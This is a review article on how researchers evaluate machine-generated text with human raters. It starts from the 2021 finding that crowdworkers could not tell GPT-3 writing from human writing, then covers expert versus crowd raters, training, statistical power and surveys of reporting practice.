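# What the GPT-3 detection result means for human evaluation of generated text

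## The GPT-3 detection study and its recommendations

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer, including translations, summaries, chatbot replies, weather reports and stories. NLG researchers have most trusted human judgment to tell whether one system writes better than another. In 2021, a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI found that evaluators, when asked in the usual quick and cheap way, could not distinguish human writing from that of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had introduced the year before.

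### Why researchers trusted human ratings

*Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020), a survey of the field's methods, calls human ratings the gold standard because generated text is meant for human readers. The alternatives were also weak. Most automatic metrics count how many words or phrases a generated text shares with a reference text, which is a human-written text for the same prompt. This works tolerably when a prompt has only a few good answers, but a story can continue in thousands of good ways, and an excellent continuation may share almost no phrases with the reference. Researchers therefore judged new metrics by how well they matched human ratings. Of 26 generation papers at one large conference in 2018, 20 included a human evaluation. *Text Generation* (2024), a systematic review, still ranks human evaluation as the most reliable approach to the subtler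 aspects of a text, despite its cost and the disagreement among raters.

People can judge a text by itself or by what it does for its users. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary program that writes weather reports for engineers on an oil platform. Checking whether the reports are readable and correct is intrinsic evaluation, while checking whether they help the engineers plan drilling and maintenance better is extrinsic evaluation. In a real extrinsic evaluation, researchers sent smokers computer-written letters urging them to quit and counted how many did. Such studies are slow and expensive, and they need the right users, so nearly all human evaluation is intrinsic.

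Much human evaluation also relies on crowdworkers, people paid per small task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowdworkers are cheap, quick to recruit, and more geographically varied than people who live near a laboratory, but the quality of their work is harder to control. Researchers accepted this drawback because they assumed that rating a text usually takes no skill beyond knowing the language, an assumption Celikyilmaz and colleagues state openly.

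A common check on raters is how far they agree. The simple percentage of matching answers misleads, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Suppose two raters each answer "human" two times in three without reading anything. They will still give the same answer in 5 cases out of 9, or 56%. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

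Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and the two raters who never read the texts would get about 0. Alpha may be low because the task is badly defined or because the texts don't differ in any way that raters can reliably notice.

### The first experiment

In one popular form of human evaluation, based on Alan Turing's test, judges read a text and try to tell whether a machine wrote it. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), another survey, treats human evaluation in general as a stand-in for that test. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) ran a test of this kind on GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They found that people identified the source of its news articles with 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

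In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked what such a result reveals about the judges. They used stories, news articles and recipes. The human-written stories came from a Reddit writing forum and all began "Once upon a time", the news came from 15 local American newspapers, and the recipes came from a large collection scraped from the web. For each kind of text, they took 50 human-written examples and generated 50 with GPT-3 and 50 with its much smaller predecessor GPT-2, prompting both models with the same three human-written samples. They cut every passage at the first sentence ending after 100 words.

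Each rater read five passages, some written by humans and some by a single model, and rated each as definitely human-written, possibly human-written, possibly machine-generated or definitely machine-generated. Raters who chose the first option explained why, and the others described what they would change to make the text seem more human. Raters earned $1.25 for the set. The researchers admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, and they excluded people whose explanations were copied, vague or at odds with their ratings. Across this experiment and the follow-up, they rejected 445 people, 18.6% of participants, so the remaining raters were, if anything, more careful than the platform's average. The first experiment kept 780 people, 130 for each pairing of model and text type, and gathered 3,900 judgments.

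Raters were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2, significantly better than chance, and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure is based on 1,950 judgments. If those are treated as independent, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the study was unlikely to miss a substantial ability in the group as a whole. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Raters barely agreed with one another on the GPT-3 sets, with alpha between 0.00 and 0.05.

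An accuracy of 50% can result from different patterns of error. The GPT-3 figures can be applied to an example of 100 texts, half of them machine-generated. Recall, the share of machine texts that raters correctly flagged, was about 0.36, or 18 of the 50. Raters answered "human" about 65% of the time, so they gave about 35 "machine" answers in all, of which about 17 were for human texts. Allowing for rounding, raters flagged both kinds of text at the same rate, so a "machine" verdict carried no information about who had written the passage.

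The raters' tendency to answer "human" does not explain this, because their accuracy would have been 85% if all 35 of their "machine" answers had been correct. They were also no less confident with GPT-3 than with GPT-2. About half of their answers for each model were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

Clark and colleagues then read 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 groups and labeled the reasons in them. Of the labels, 47% concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style, and 25% concerned content, such as whether the text was accurate, consistent or sensible. The remaining 28% concerned raters' beliefs about what machines can do. One rater thought a person had written a text because it "talked about love which robots know nothing about". Another took a missing Oxford comma as proof that the writer was human. Someone also thought no machine could have written a story, in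 fact by GPT-3, about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son.

Raters also gave the same reasons for opposite judgments. Some attributed spelling mistakes to a careless human and others to a flawed machine, and they also disagreed about whether formality and clarity suggested a human or a machine. This helps to explain the near-zero alpha.

### Three short trainings

If raters focus on the wrong features of a text, training might help. Clark and colleagues recruited 1,170 new participants and gave each of them one of three trainings before they evaluated the same GPT-3 and human texts. All three trainings were short enough to keep the evaluation cheap.

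The first was a set of written instructions that told raters to watch for repetition and factual errors and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. The second gave them three example passages. Raters guessed the source of each, then saw the right answer with a short explanation. The third showed each of those passages beside a text from the other source, human or machine, and asked which one the machine had written. Pay rose with the amount of reading, to $1.75 for the examples and $2.25 for the comparisons.

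The table shows the results alongside those of the untrained raters. The two columns of counts come from applying the arithmetic above to each condition, using recall and the share of "human" answers averaged over the three text types.

| Condition | Machine texts flagged, of 50 | Human texts flagged, of 50 | Overall accuracy | Stories | News | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no training | 24 | 16 | 58% | 62% | 57% | 55% |
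| GPT-3, no training | 18 | 18 | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-3, instructions | 20 | 18 | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-3, examples | 25 | 20 | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-3, comparison | 25 | 23 | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% |

Only the worked examples raised overall accuracy significantly, to 55%, and the gain was not significant within any single type of text. Accuracy rose most for stories, perhaps because the examples dispelled the belief that machines cannot be creative. Raters who had seen examples caught about seven more machine texts in 50 and mislabeled about two more human ones. Raters given the comparison training caught almost as many machine texts but mislabeled more human ones, so much of what they had learned was to be more suspicious of all texts.

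The examples changed what raters looked at more than they improved accuracy. In another 150 explanations, the share of labels about content doubled to 50%, and the share about form fell to about a third. Agreement between raters stayed low, with alpha no higher than 0.11 under any training. "Definitely" answers rose from about half to nearly two thirds, but accuracy rose only five points, so confidence would have badly misled a researcher who took it as a sign of good raters.

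Clark and colleagues also tried a fourth training, in which people rewrote generated text to make it more human. They dropped it because fewer than 30% of workers stayed with the task and the researchers had to reject over half of the work. This is a limit of the platform, at least at the pay they offered, and suggests that more demanding exercises may need a different workforce.

### What the researchers recommended

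The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Clark and colleagues addressed its recommendations to the whole field. The mildest is that researchers who must keep running small batches on a crowdwork platform should train their raters with examples. The evidence for this is the modest five-point gain and the shift in raters' attention toward content. For researchers with more time, they suggested keeping a qualified group of raters and training them at length, though they had not tested this.

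They also advised asking raters for their reasons. A researcher who asks how human a text seems may be thinking about whether it makes sense and is accurate, while the raters are grading punctuation. Researchers can't see this mismatch from the scores alone, but in this study they could see it in the raters' explanations.

A third request was that researchers publish the instructions and training they give raters. Raters judged the same texts with 50% or 55% accuracy depending on what they saw beforehand, so readers cannot compare evaluations without knowing what the raters saw. Papers often left out even more basic facts. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite a sample in which only 57% of papers gave the number of participants.

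The broadest recommendation is to move away from small, stand-alone rating tasks. By default the raters judged the surface of the text, which GPT-3 already handled well. Its remaining mistakes were more often in the content, where readers have to follow the meaning to catch them, and raters paid by the task have an incentive to read fast. Clark and colleagues wanted settings that give people a reason to read closely. One example they gave is the game that Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) describe in *RoFT*, in which players try to find where a passage changes from human to machine writing. The game may well hold attention better, but it still tests detection. Players who passed an attention check found the exact boundary 15.8% of the time and on average placed it about two sentences late.

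The last recommendation, to test whether a text is useful, departs further from the Turing format. The clearest example is *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues, 2020), which used 200 recent requests for advice from Reddit. Workers saw each request with the top-rated human reply and a model's reply, without knowing which was which, and chose the more helpful one. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. A model as helpful as the best human advice would win half the time. GPT-3 won 4% of the time. The best model, an 11-billion-parameter T5 that the researchers had trained further on some 600,000 pieces of advice, won 14.5%. As a check, the researchers also compared the second-ranked human reply with the top-rated one, and it won 41%.

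Mechanical Turk workers were the judges in both tasks, yet about 64% of GPT-3's texts passed for human in one, and GPT-3 lost 96% of its contests in the other. Several conditions changed along with the question, which went from "who wrote this?" to "which is more helpful?" The advice raters had passed a qualification exam, they compared texts side by side, and their votes were pooled. The human text was selected as the best from a whole discussion thread, while Clark and colleagues had used ordinary stories that nobody had filtered for quality. GPT-3 also had a harder job, since the requests were too long to leave room for sample answers in its prompt. *TuringAdvice* shows that crowdworkers can find large differences between machine and human writing under some conditions, but not which of those conditions were responsible.

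### Two readings of the failure

Raters may fail to tell GPT-3's passages from people's for two reasons. The passages may have been equally good, in which case the raters were right to find no difference, or they may have differed in important ways that the raters missed. In either case, we would expect an accuracy of 50% and an alpha near zero.

Some of the study's evidence supports the second reading. Training raters with examples raised accuracy on the same texts, so there must have been something to detect. In a small pilot with 22 crowdworkers and 11 graduate students in language processing, the most accurate raters attended to things like repetition, and the students mentioned repetition, factual accuracy and common sense more often than the crowdworkers did. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 sometimes repeats itself, contradicts itself and loses coherence over long passages.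 An excerpt of a little over 100 words gives raters few chances to notice these faults.

A direct search for errors partly supports each reading. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, paid crowdworkers $40 to complete a long training and qualification test, then had them mark and explain every problem they saw in news paragraphs, without telling them who had written each one. Ten people read each paragraph, because any one worker had a low to moderate chance of noticing a given error, though the problems they marked were usually real. With all the models on the same settings, GPT-3's paragraphs contained more errors than the human ones. This seems to support the second reading, and it suggests why a single quick reader would miss the difference. But when GPT-3 always picked its most likely next word, with a penalty for words it had already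 used, its paragraphs had as few marked errors as human writing. Without the penalty, the same method did worse than GPT-2. Whether the texts were "equally good" therefore depends partly on the model's settings, and Clark and colleagues tested only one.

Even a perfect detector could not settle how good a text is, because a harmless habit can give away its source. Clark and colleagues asked only about authorship, whereas Zellers and colleagues asked only about helpfulness. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that 19 expert annotators identified the source of texts with 87.6% accuracy on average, yet those who also gave preferences chose the human version only about half the time. The 49.9% in the 2021 study measures detection, so it is compatible with GPT-3 writing as well as people or noticeably worse. Finding out which would require keeping the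 texts fixed and changing either the raters or the question.

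## Experiments on who judges text and how they are asked

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) varied both who rated stories and how the raters were asked, using stories whose relative quality was hardly in doubt. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and paired a Reddit user's story for each prompt with one by a medium-sized GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the forum's stories. They cut every story to 150 words or fewer. GPT-2's stories were usually grammatical but often strayed from the prompt almost immediately, so a sound evaluation should rate them lower on most qualities other than grammar.

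Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence (how well its sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt, and likability. The crowdworkers were all in English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Some saw only human-written stories, some only GPT-2 stories, and some both for the same prompt, side by side. Each worker was in only one of these groups. Three English teachers, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, rated all the human-written stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later. They did not know that a machine had written the second batch.

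The table gives the average scores. A new group of crowdworkers rated the human stories on each of three days, so the first row shows a range.

| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one kind only | Human | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Crowdworkers, one kind only | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowdworkers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
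| Crowdworkers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Crowdworkers who rated either only human stories or only GPT-2 stories gave the two kinds similar scores, with averages that differed by at most about 0.3 points. The same 200 stories were rated on three days, and the qualities on which human stories scored significantly higher changed each time. They were coherence and relevance on the first day, relevance and likability on the second, and only coherence on the third. A study run only on the third day would have found no significant difference between GPT-2 and people on three of the four qualities.

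When raters saw human and GPT-2 stories side by side, the gap in scores grew to 0.44 points for coherence, 0.79 for relevance and 0.49 for likability, roughly two thirds of the gaps in the teachers' scores. Most of the change came from lower scores for GPT-2, while scores for the human stories changed little or not at all. Karpinska and colleagues think that raters become generous when they see only incoherent stories, and that seeing a human story alongside the machine's reminds them what deserves a good score.

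The teachers distinguished human from generated stories without seeing them in pairs, but they had just graded 200 human stories, which gave them a standard of comparison. They also said they needed to rate 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, while most crowdworkers rated only one or two. The experiment can't show how much of the teachers' advantage came from teaching English and how much from practice and the order of the batches.

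Some of the crowdworkers barely read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story. Mechanical Turk's own timings don't show this, because a worker can open several tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. The platform logged one worker at 360 seconds per story, but the median gap between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. Tightening the entry requirements to a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks hardly helped, as 35% of the ratings still came from workers this fast. When the researchers removed the fast workers from the second day's data, the coherence score for the human-written stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38.

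The teachers had trouble too. They spent an average of 70 seconds on each human story and 87 on each GPT-2 story. They found coherence the hardest quality to judge because they kept looking for an author's intention in passages that had none. They didn't agree especially well, with an alpha of 0.14 for the coherence of human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's. When two of them met to discuss 60 of their worst disagreements, they resolved about 80%. The rest remained because one teacher rated more strictly than the other.

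Because few researchers know three English teachers willing to rate stories, Karpinska and colleagues repeated the study with three certified teachers hired on Upwork, a freelancing site. These teachers also rated the human stories significantly higher than the generated ones on everything except grammar. For coherence, the ratings were 4.55 and 3.99. Collecting three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first teachers and $262.50 on Upwork.

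At those prices, the researchers advise using expert raters, such as language teachers, whenever possible. For studies that have to use Mechanical Turk, they recommend showing human text beside the machine's, removing workers based on their actual working time, limiting how many items each person rates, testing workers' English, and giving them practice items first.

### From GPT-2 back to GPT-3

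These results favor the second reading of the GPT-3 study, in which the passages differed and the raters missed the difference. They show that the usual method can produce a near tie between texts of plainly unequal quality, so a tie is weak evidence that two sets of texts are equally good.

Karpinska and colleagues could fault their crowdworkers because they had good reason to expect a difference between human and generated text. With GPT-3, whether there was a difference was the question, so it doesn't follow that its passages were worse than people's. GPT-3 also had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2.

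The two experiments also failed in different ways. Clark and colleagues mixed human and machine passages in each rater's set, so their raters could make some of the comparisons that the story raters could not. They had some ability to detect GPT-2's text but none with GPT-3's. Generous marking can't explain the difference, because the method stayed the same while the text changed. Some of the difference is probably due to better writing, at least on the surface and over a hundred words.

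### Readers who know how models write

Experience teaching English may not be the most useful expertise for telling who wrote a text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested people who work with AI-generated prose. The 300 nonfiction articles were each under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro). Each reader was paid $2 an article to label it as human or AI, give a confidence score, and write a paragraph of explanation.

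Five readers who often used AI for writing judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one. Four readers who never used AI, or never used it for writing, judged the first 60 articles and did about as well as guessing. They flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. They were nearly as confident as the first group, with a rating of 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4.

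Nine people is a very small sample, and the researchers chose the five experts for being good at the task. They began with five readers of mixed background, and one who edited AI text daily did almost perfectly. They then found ten more people with experience like the editor's and gave them five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the first 60 articles, where four of them reached the required 90%.

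Those 60 articles were part of the entrance test, so the other 240 are the fairer measure, and the majority vote was wrong on one of them. But six of the ten candidates had the right background and did not qualify, so frequent use of AI does not guarantee skill. Skill also varied among the chosen five. One caught only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles, which the majority vote does not reveal. The study shows how well a selected panel can do, as intended, but gives little evidence of how common such people are.

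The experts' explanations suggest that they had learned how certain models write. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, and they knew words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true. The experts' knowledge may not carry over to other models. One expert who had never used Claude caught fewer machine articles in the Claude batch and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones, although three others without Claude experience did very well.

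*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that people cannot tell machine text from human text. In the study, 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of short news texts by moving a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". The average position was almost the same for both kinds of text, and it was near the midpoint for each of six models from 2023 and 2024.

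The study is weaker than its size suggests. Machines wrote about 98% of the texts. If the judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. Loth and colleagues also state that every participant judged at least five texts, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people average only 2.2 each.

Even so, the result may well be right for ordinary readers, because the inexperienced readers in the other study did no better. Those four read the same full-length articles as the experts, answered the same question and also had to write out their reasons. Only the people differed, yet the inexperienced readers performed near chance and the experts almost perfectly. The choice of models can't explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, since both used GPT-4o. Short fragments and a quick slider probably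 make detection harder still, though neither study tested this directly. Loth and colleagues also found that people who reported more familiarity with fake news judged the source of texts more accurately (a correlation of 0.35), so skill varied somewhat among their participants even though the average was flat.

Experts' ability to identify AI text varies between studies. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work by Fiedler and Döpke in which even experts did only slightly better than chance, and professional-level AI text was especially hard to classify. The expert annotators of Wang and colleagues did far better. Readers of such studies need to know what the experts were expert in and whether anyone tested them before the experiment.

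### Marking errors and finding the boundary

Researchers had meanwhile tried keeping ordinary raters but changing their task. In the error-marking study by Dou and colleagues, trained crowdworkers gave each faulty stretch of text one of ten labels and a severity rating. The labels covered language errors such as redundancy, factual errors such as bad arithmetic, and places where a reader would need to look something up.

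This gave much more detail than a single score. Incoherence and mistakes about common knowledge became rarer from GPT-2 to GPT-3, while arithmetic errors and departures from the prompt had stopped declining. Human-written text had the most passages that raters could not follow or verify without help. Raters asked a general question about quality might have counted those passages against the human writers.

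Ten workers marked each paragraph and earned $3.50 each, or $35 in total. At that rate, 200 paragraphs would cost $7,000, compared with less than $200 for the English teachers' scores. A smaller group would have missed a lot, because a single worker found 35% of the redundant text and 9% of the self-contradictions marked by the other nine combined. The method suits a researcher who wants to know what is wrong with a model's writing, but it would be a slow way to find out which of two models is better.

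In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) reused their boundary-finding game to test whether people improve with practice. Players read ten sentences one at a time, stopped where they thought the machine text began, and then saw the right answer. Over 21,646 rounds, they found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The players were university students on an artificial intelligence course, and most of the machine text came from versions of GPT-2. A further test with GPT-3 was inconclusive.

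One group of students received the same course credit whatever they scored, and their scores did not rise with practice. A second group earned credit in proportion to their points and had a detailed guide to the signs of machine text. This group improved with practice, with a correlation of 0.53 between rounds played and points. Both groups saw the answer after every round, so feedback alone was apparently not enough to raise scores. The experiment can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the reward, but of the exit survey questions, whether a student had read the guide best predicted a high score.

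The players' reasons fit what Clark and colleagues saw in 2021. Players who stopped because of bad grammar earned an average of 1.78 points out of 5, compared with 2.57 for those who cited a failure of common sense. The short trainings in the 2021 study had directed people toward the better clues but did not reward right answers.

### Translators and the same scale

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) is a cleaner test of the raters themselves because it gave professionals and crowdworkers the same scale for judging translations. It used news translations from a 2020 competition, English to German and Chinese to English, with ten versions of each text. People wrote three of the German versions and two of the English ones. Both groups rated each sentence from 0 to 6 and could see the rest of the document.

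The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers did not. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked the human versions second and seventh out of ten, and their average scores for all ten versions fell between 4.83 and 5.11. The professionals gave lower scores overall and made finer distinctions, scoring the human versions at 4.34 and 4.29 and the best machine version at 4.03. Freitag and colleagues collected three professional ratings per sentence and only one from the crowd, but with some 2,000 sentences per version, this difference is unlikely to explain why the crowd ranked a human translation seventh.

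A separate group of professionals marked individual errors, scoring 5 points for a serious error and usually 1 for a minor one. They also ranked all the human translations first, by a wider margin. For Chinese to English, the human translations had 3.4 and 3.6 error points per sentence, compared with 5.0 for the best machine translation. Whether human or machine translation came first here depended on who the raters were, and the more laborious task made the human lead clearer.

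People with relevant training can still produce a poor ranking if the rating procedure collects too little information. The competition's own English-to-German ratings came from researchers and translators, who ranked one of the human translations last. The professionals whom Freitag and colleagues hired ranked it third. The competition had gathered less than half a rating per sentence on average and had not asked raters to identify individual errors.

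### When experts and general readers want different things

In the story and translation experiments, the researchers could reasonably treat the experts' verdict as the better one, but that is harder to do with literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programs, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models, did the same. The 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which.

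When the models had only instructions and examples, the writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that what appear to be the same 28 writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons. The general readers chose the machine's excerpt as better written between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. They cited flow and clarity as their reasons, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner life of characters.

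The general readers hardly agreed with one another about writing quality. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance as alpha does, was 0.08, against 0.41 for the writers. Their tastes varied widely, but as a group they clearly preferred the machine's text, so they were not simply guessing. In many evaluations, agreement this low would still be a reason to discard their answers.

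The writers' judgments also call for some caution. The same group wrote and judged the human excerpts, and its members had trained in similar programs, so they may have rewarded a shared idea of good prose. The more confidently detection software identified an excerpt as machine-made, the less the writers liked it, a pattern that was much weaker among general readers. The writers' dislike of clichés, which is a fair objection, explained only about a sixth of this effect.

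But their preference changed when the researchers trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works at a time. The writers then chose its excerpts for quality an estimated 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) collects older studies that show a similar split. Average readers rated AI writing above that of top human writers, while literary experts rated professional writers above AI. The teachers saw something in GPT-2's wandering stories that the crowdworkers had missed. The general readers in the 2025 study may also have missed some things, but they were reporting what they enjoyed as well. To learn whether a story will please the public, a researcher has to ask members of the public, and enough of them to get a reliable average.

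## Surveys of research practice since the study

Karpinska and colleagues opened their paper on story ratings with a survey of how researchers used crowdworkers before the GPT-3 study appeared. They read 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk workers to judge open-ended English text such as stories, metaphors and puns. Of these, 32 did not report what qualifications the workers needed, 35 did not report what the workers earned, and 14 did not report the number of raters. Only 11 mentioned limiting the work to English-speaking countries or testing the workers' English. Among papers that gave figures, the most common choices were 100 texts and three ratings of each.

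### Choosing a model and describing one

Elizabeth Clark, the first author of the GPT-3 study, later wrote a broader critique with two colleagues at Google. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) reviewed some 20 years of complaints about how researchers evaluate generated text. They argue that most evaluations help researchers choose the best of several models but not describe how good a model is.

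People can choose between models using little more than each one's average score, but that score doesn't show what a model gets wrong or how often. Suppose one program writes clumsy but accurate summaries, and another writes smooth ones that invent a fact one time in 20. Raters who go by style will give the second program a higher score, which won't reveal the invented facts.

Gehrmann and colleagues group the problems of human evaluation under four questions: what raters measure, how they measure it, whether the data can support the conclusion, and who the raters are.

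Researchers often don't make clear what they are measuring. One review that Gehrmann and colleagues cite found 204 named qualities in 165 papers, which reduced to 71 distinct ones. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings. Of the 478 questions about quality in those papers, 279 had no definition. Precise definitions help, but they are slow and expensive to apply. One detailed procedure for finding factual errors produced high agreement between raters, but each 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30.

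How researchers phrase a question also affects the answers. Asking how much more fluent text A is than text B implies that A is better. Raters also tend to judge longer summaries as more informative, so a wordy model may gain an advantage that has little to do with the quality of its writing.

In discussing the choice of raters, Gehrmann and colleagues draw on the experiments with teachers and translators, but they leave open whether crowdworkers do worse because they lack expertise or because researchers give them bad tasks. In one investigation, 28% of Mechanical Turk studies had flawed, vague or insufficient instructions, and workers rated 35% of the people who hired them as poor payers. The short trainings in the GPT-3 study suggest that clearer instructions alone would not be enough, but the study did not test better pay or longer training.

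To address these problems, Gehrmann and colleagues propose that researchers decide what skills a task needs, check that their raters have them, and plan how many judgments to collect. They also want the field to make extrinsic evaluation easier to run, and researchers to publish evaluation reports that describe where a model fails. A report on a news summarizer might give the expected drop in quality on a subject missing from its training data, and the share of summaries that readers could not understand.

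An audit of 66 papers from three conferences in 2021 found that 48 included a human evaluation. None of these estimated how many judgments it needed, 12 (25%) tested for statistical significance, and 10 (21%) discussed what background raters needed. Only one released its raters' individual answers. The audit was lenient, since it counted any significance test, even an unsuitable one. The GPT-3 study came out the same year, too late to have had much influence on these papers, so the audit is best read as a second baseline.

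### How many judgments a study needs

The missing sample-size estimates concern statistical power, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose raters are judging whether a person or a machine wrote each text, and their true accuracy is 55%, the level that the best-trained group reached in the GPT-3 study. A researcher wants an 80% chance of telling this apart from guessing, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of independent judgments required is

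n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. By the same formula, a study with only 100 judgments can reliably detect above-chance accuracy only if that accuracy is about 64% or higher. If the true accuracy is 55%, a study of that size will miss it more than four times in five.

The calculation also applies to studies that ask people which of two models' texts they prefer, where 50% means no preference. Comparing two groups of raters takes more data. A researcher needs about 1,560 judgments from each group to distinguish trained raters with 55% accuracy from untrained raters with 50%. The GPT-3 study had 1,950 per group, which is one reason to take its small training effect seriously.

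These numbers are minimums, because judgments are rarely independent. Five answers from one careless worker carry less information than five from different people. Small studies can detect large differences, such as GPT-3's 4% success rate against human advice in *TuringAdvice*, but differences between good models are usually smaller. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale for translations would take 10,000 judgments, even from perfect raters.

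### Practice by 2025

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, give the most detailed picture of recent practice. They screened 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 for human evaluations of long-form generated text, excluding translation and computer code. They then checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand for 20 details that readers need to understand or repeat an evaluation.

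The median paper reported seven of the 20 details. Not every detail applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to report 15 or 16, and only five papers reported more than 13. Almost all papers named the qualities that raters assessed (98%), and most gave the number of texts (85%) and raters (77%). About half described the instructions, 29% reported pay, and 9% reported a measure of statistical uncertainty, such as a confidence interval.

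In the survey of 2018 to 2020, 10 of 45 papers (22%) reported pay. The two surveys covered different kinds of study, so the seven-point gap is weak evidence of progress. The comparison on power is clearer, because none of the 48 evaluations from 2021 and none of the 284 later ones calculated how many judgments they needed. Among papers that gave numbers, the medians were 170 texts and three raters. By the formula above, a study of that size could reliably detect accuracy of about 56% if all 510 judgments were independent, and about 61% if the second and third ratings of each text added no information.

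Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists that authors complete when they submit a paper. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) examined two prominent ones, from the Association for Computational Linguistics and the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Both have items on raters' instructions and pay, but neither has one on statistical power. This omission may help explain why nobody calculates power, but most papers still leave out pay even though it is on both lists. Mei and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely check the answers.

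Human evaluation has also become less common in long-form work. The table gives shares computed from the counts of Mei and colleagues.

| Year | Long-form papers | With human evaluation | Share of long-form papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% | 19% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% | 20% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% | 22% |

At the association's main annual meeting, the share of long-form papers that used human evaluation fell from 66% in 2023 (192 of 289) to 44% in 2025 (351 of 806). Overall, the number of human evaluations still rose by 299 between 2024 and 2025, but the number of long-form papers rose by 1,147.

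Language models sorted the papers for these counts. When people checked 356 of the papers the models had accepted, they rejected 72. Errors on this scale could shift all the percentages, but they could explain the whole drop only if they had changed sharply in a single year.

A second survey, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller decline in human evaluation. It covered 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025, including work on translation. The share with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts in place of a person) rose from almost nothing to 46%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared their LLM judge's verdicts with people's, roughly a third of the papers that used one.

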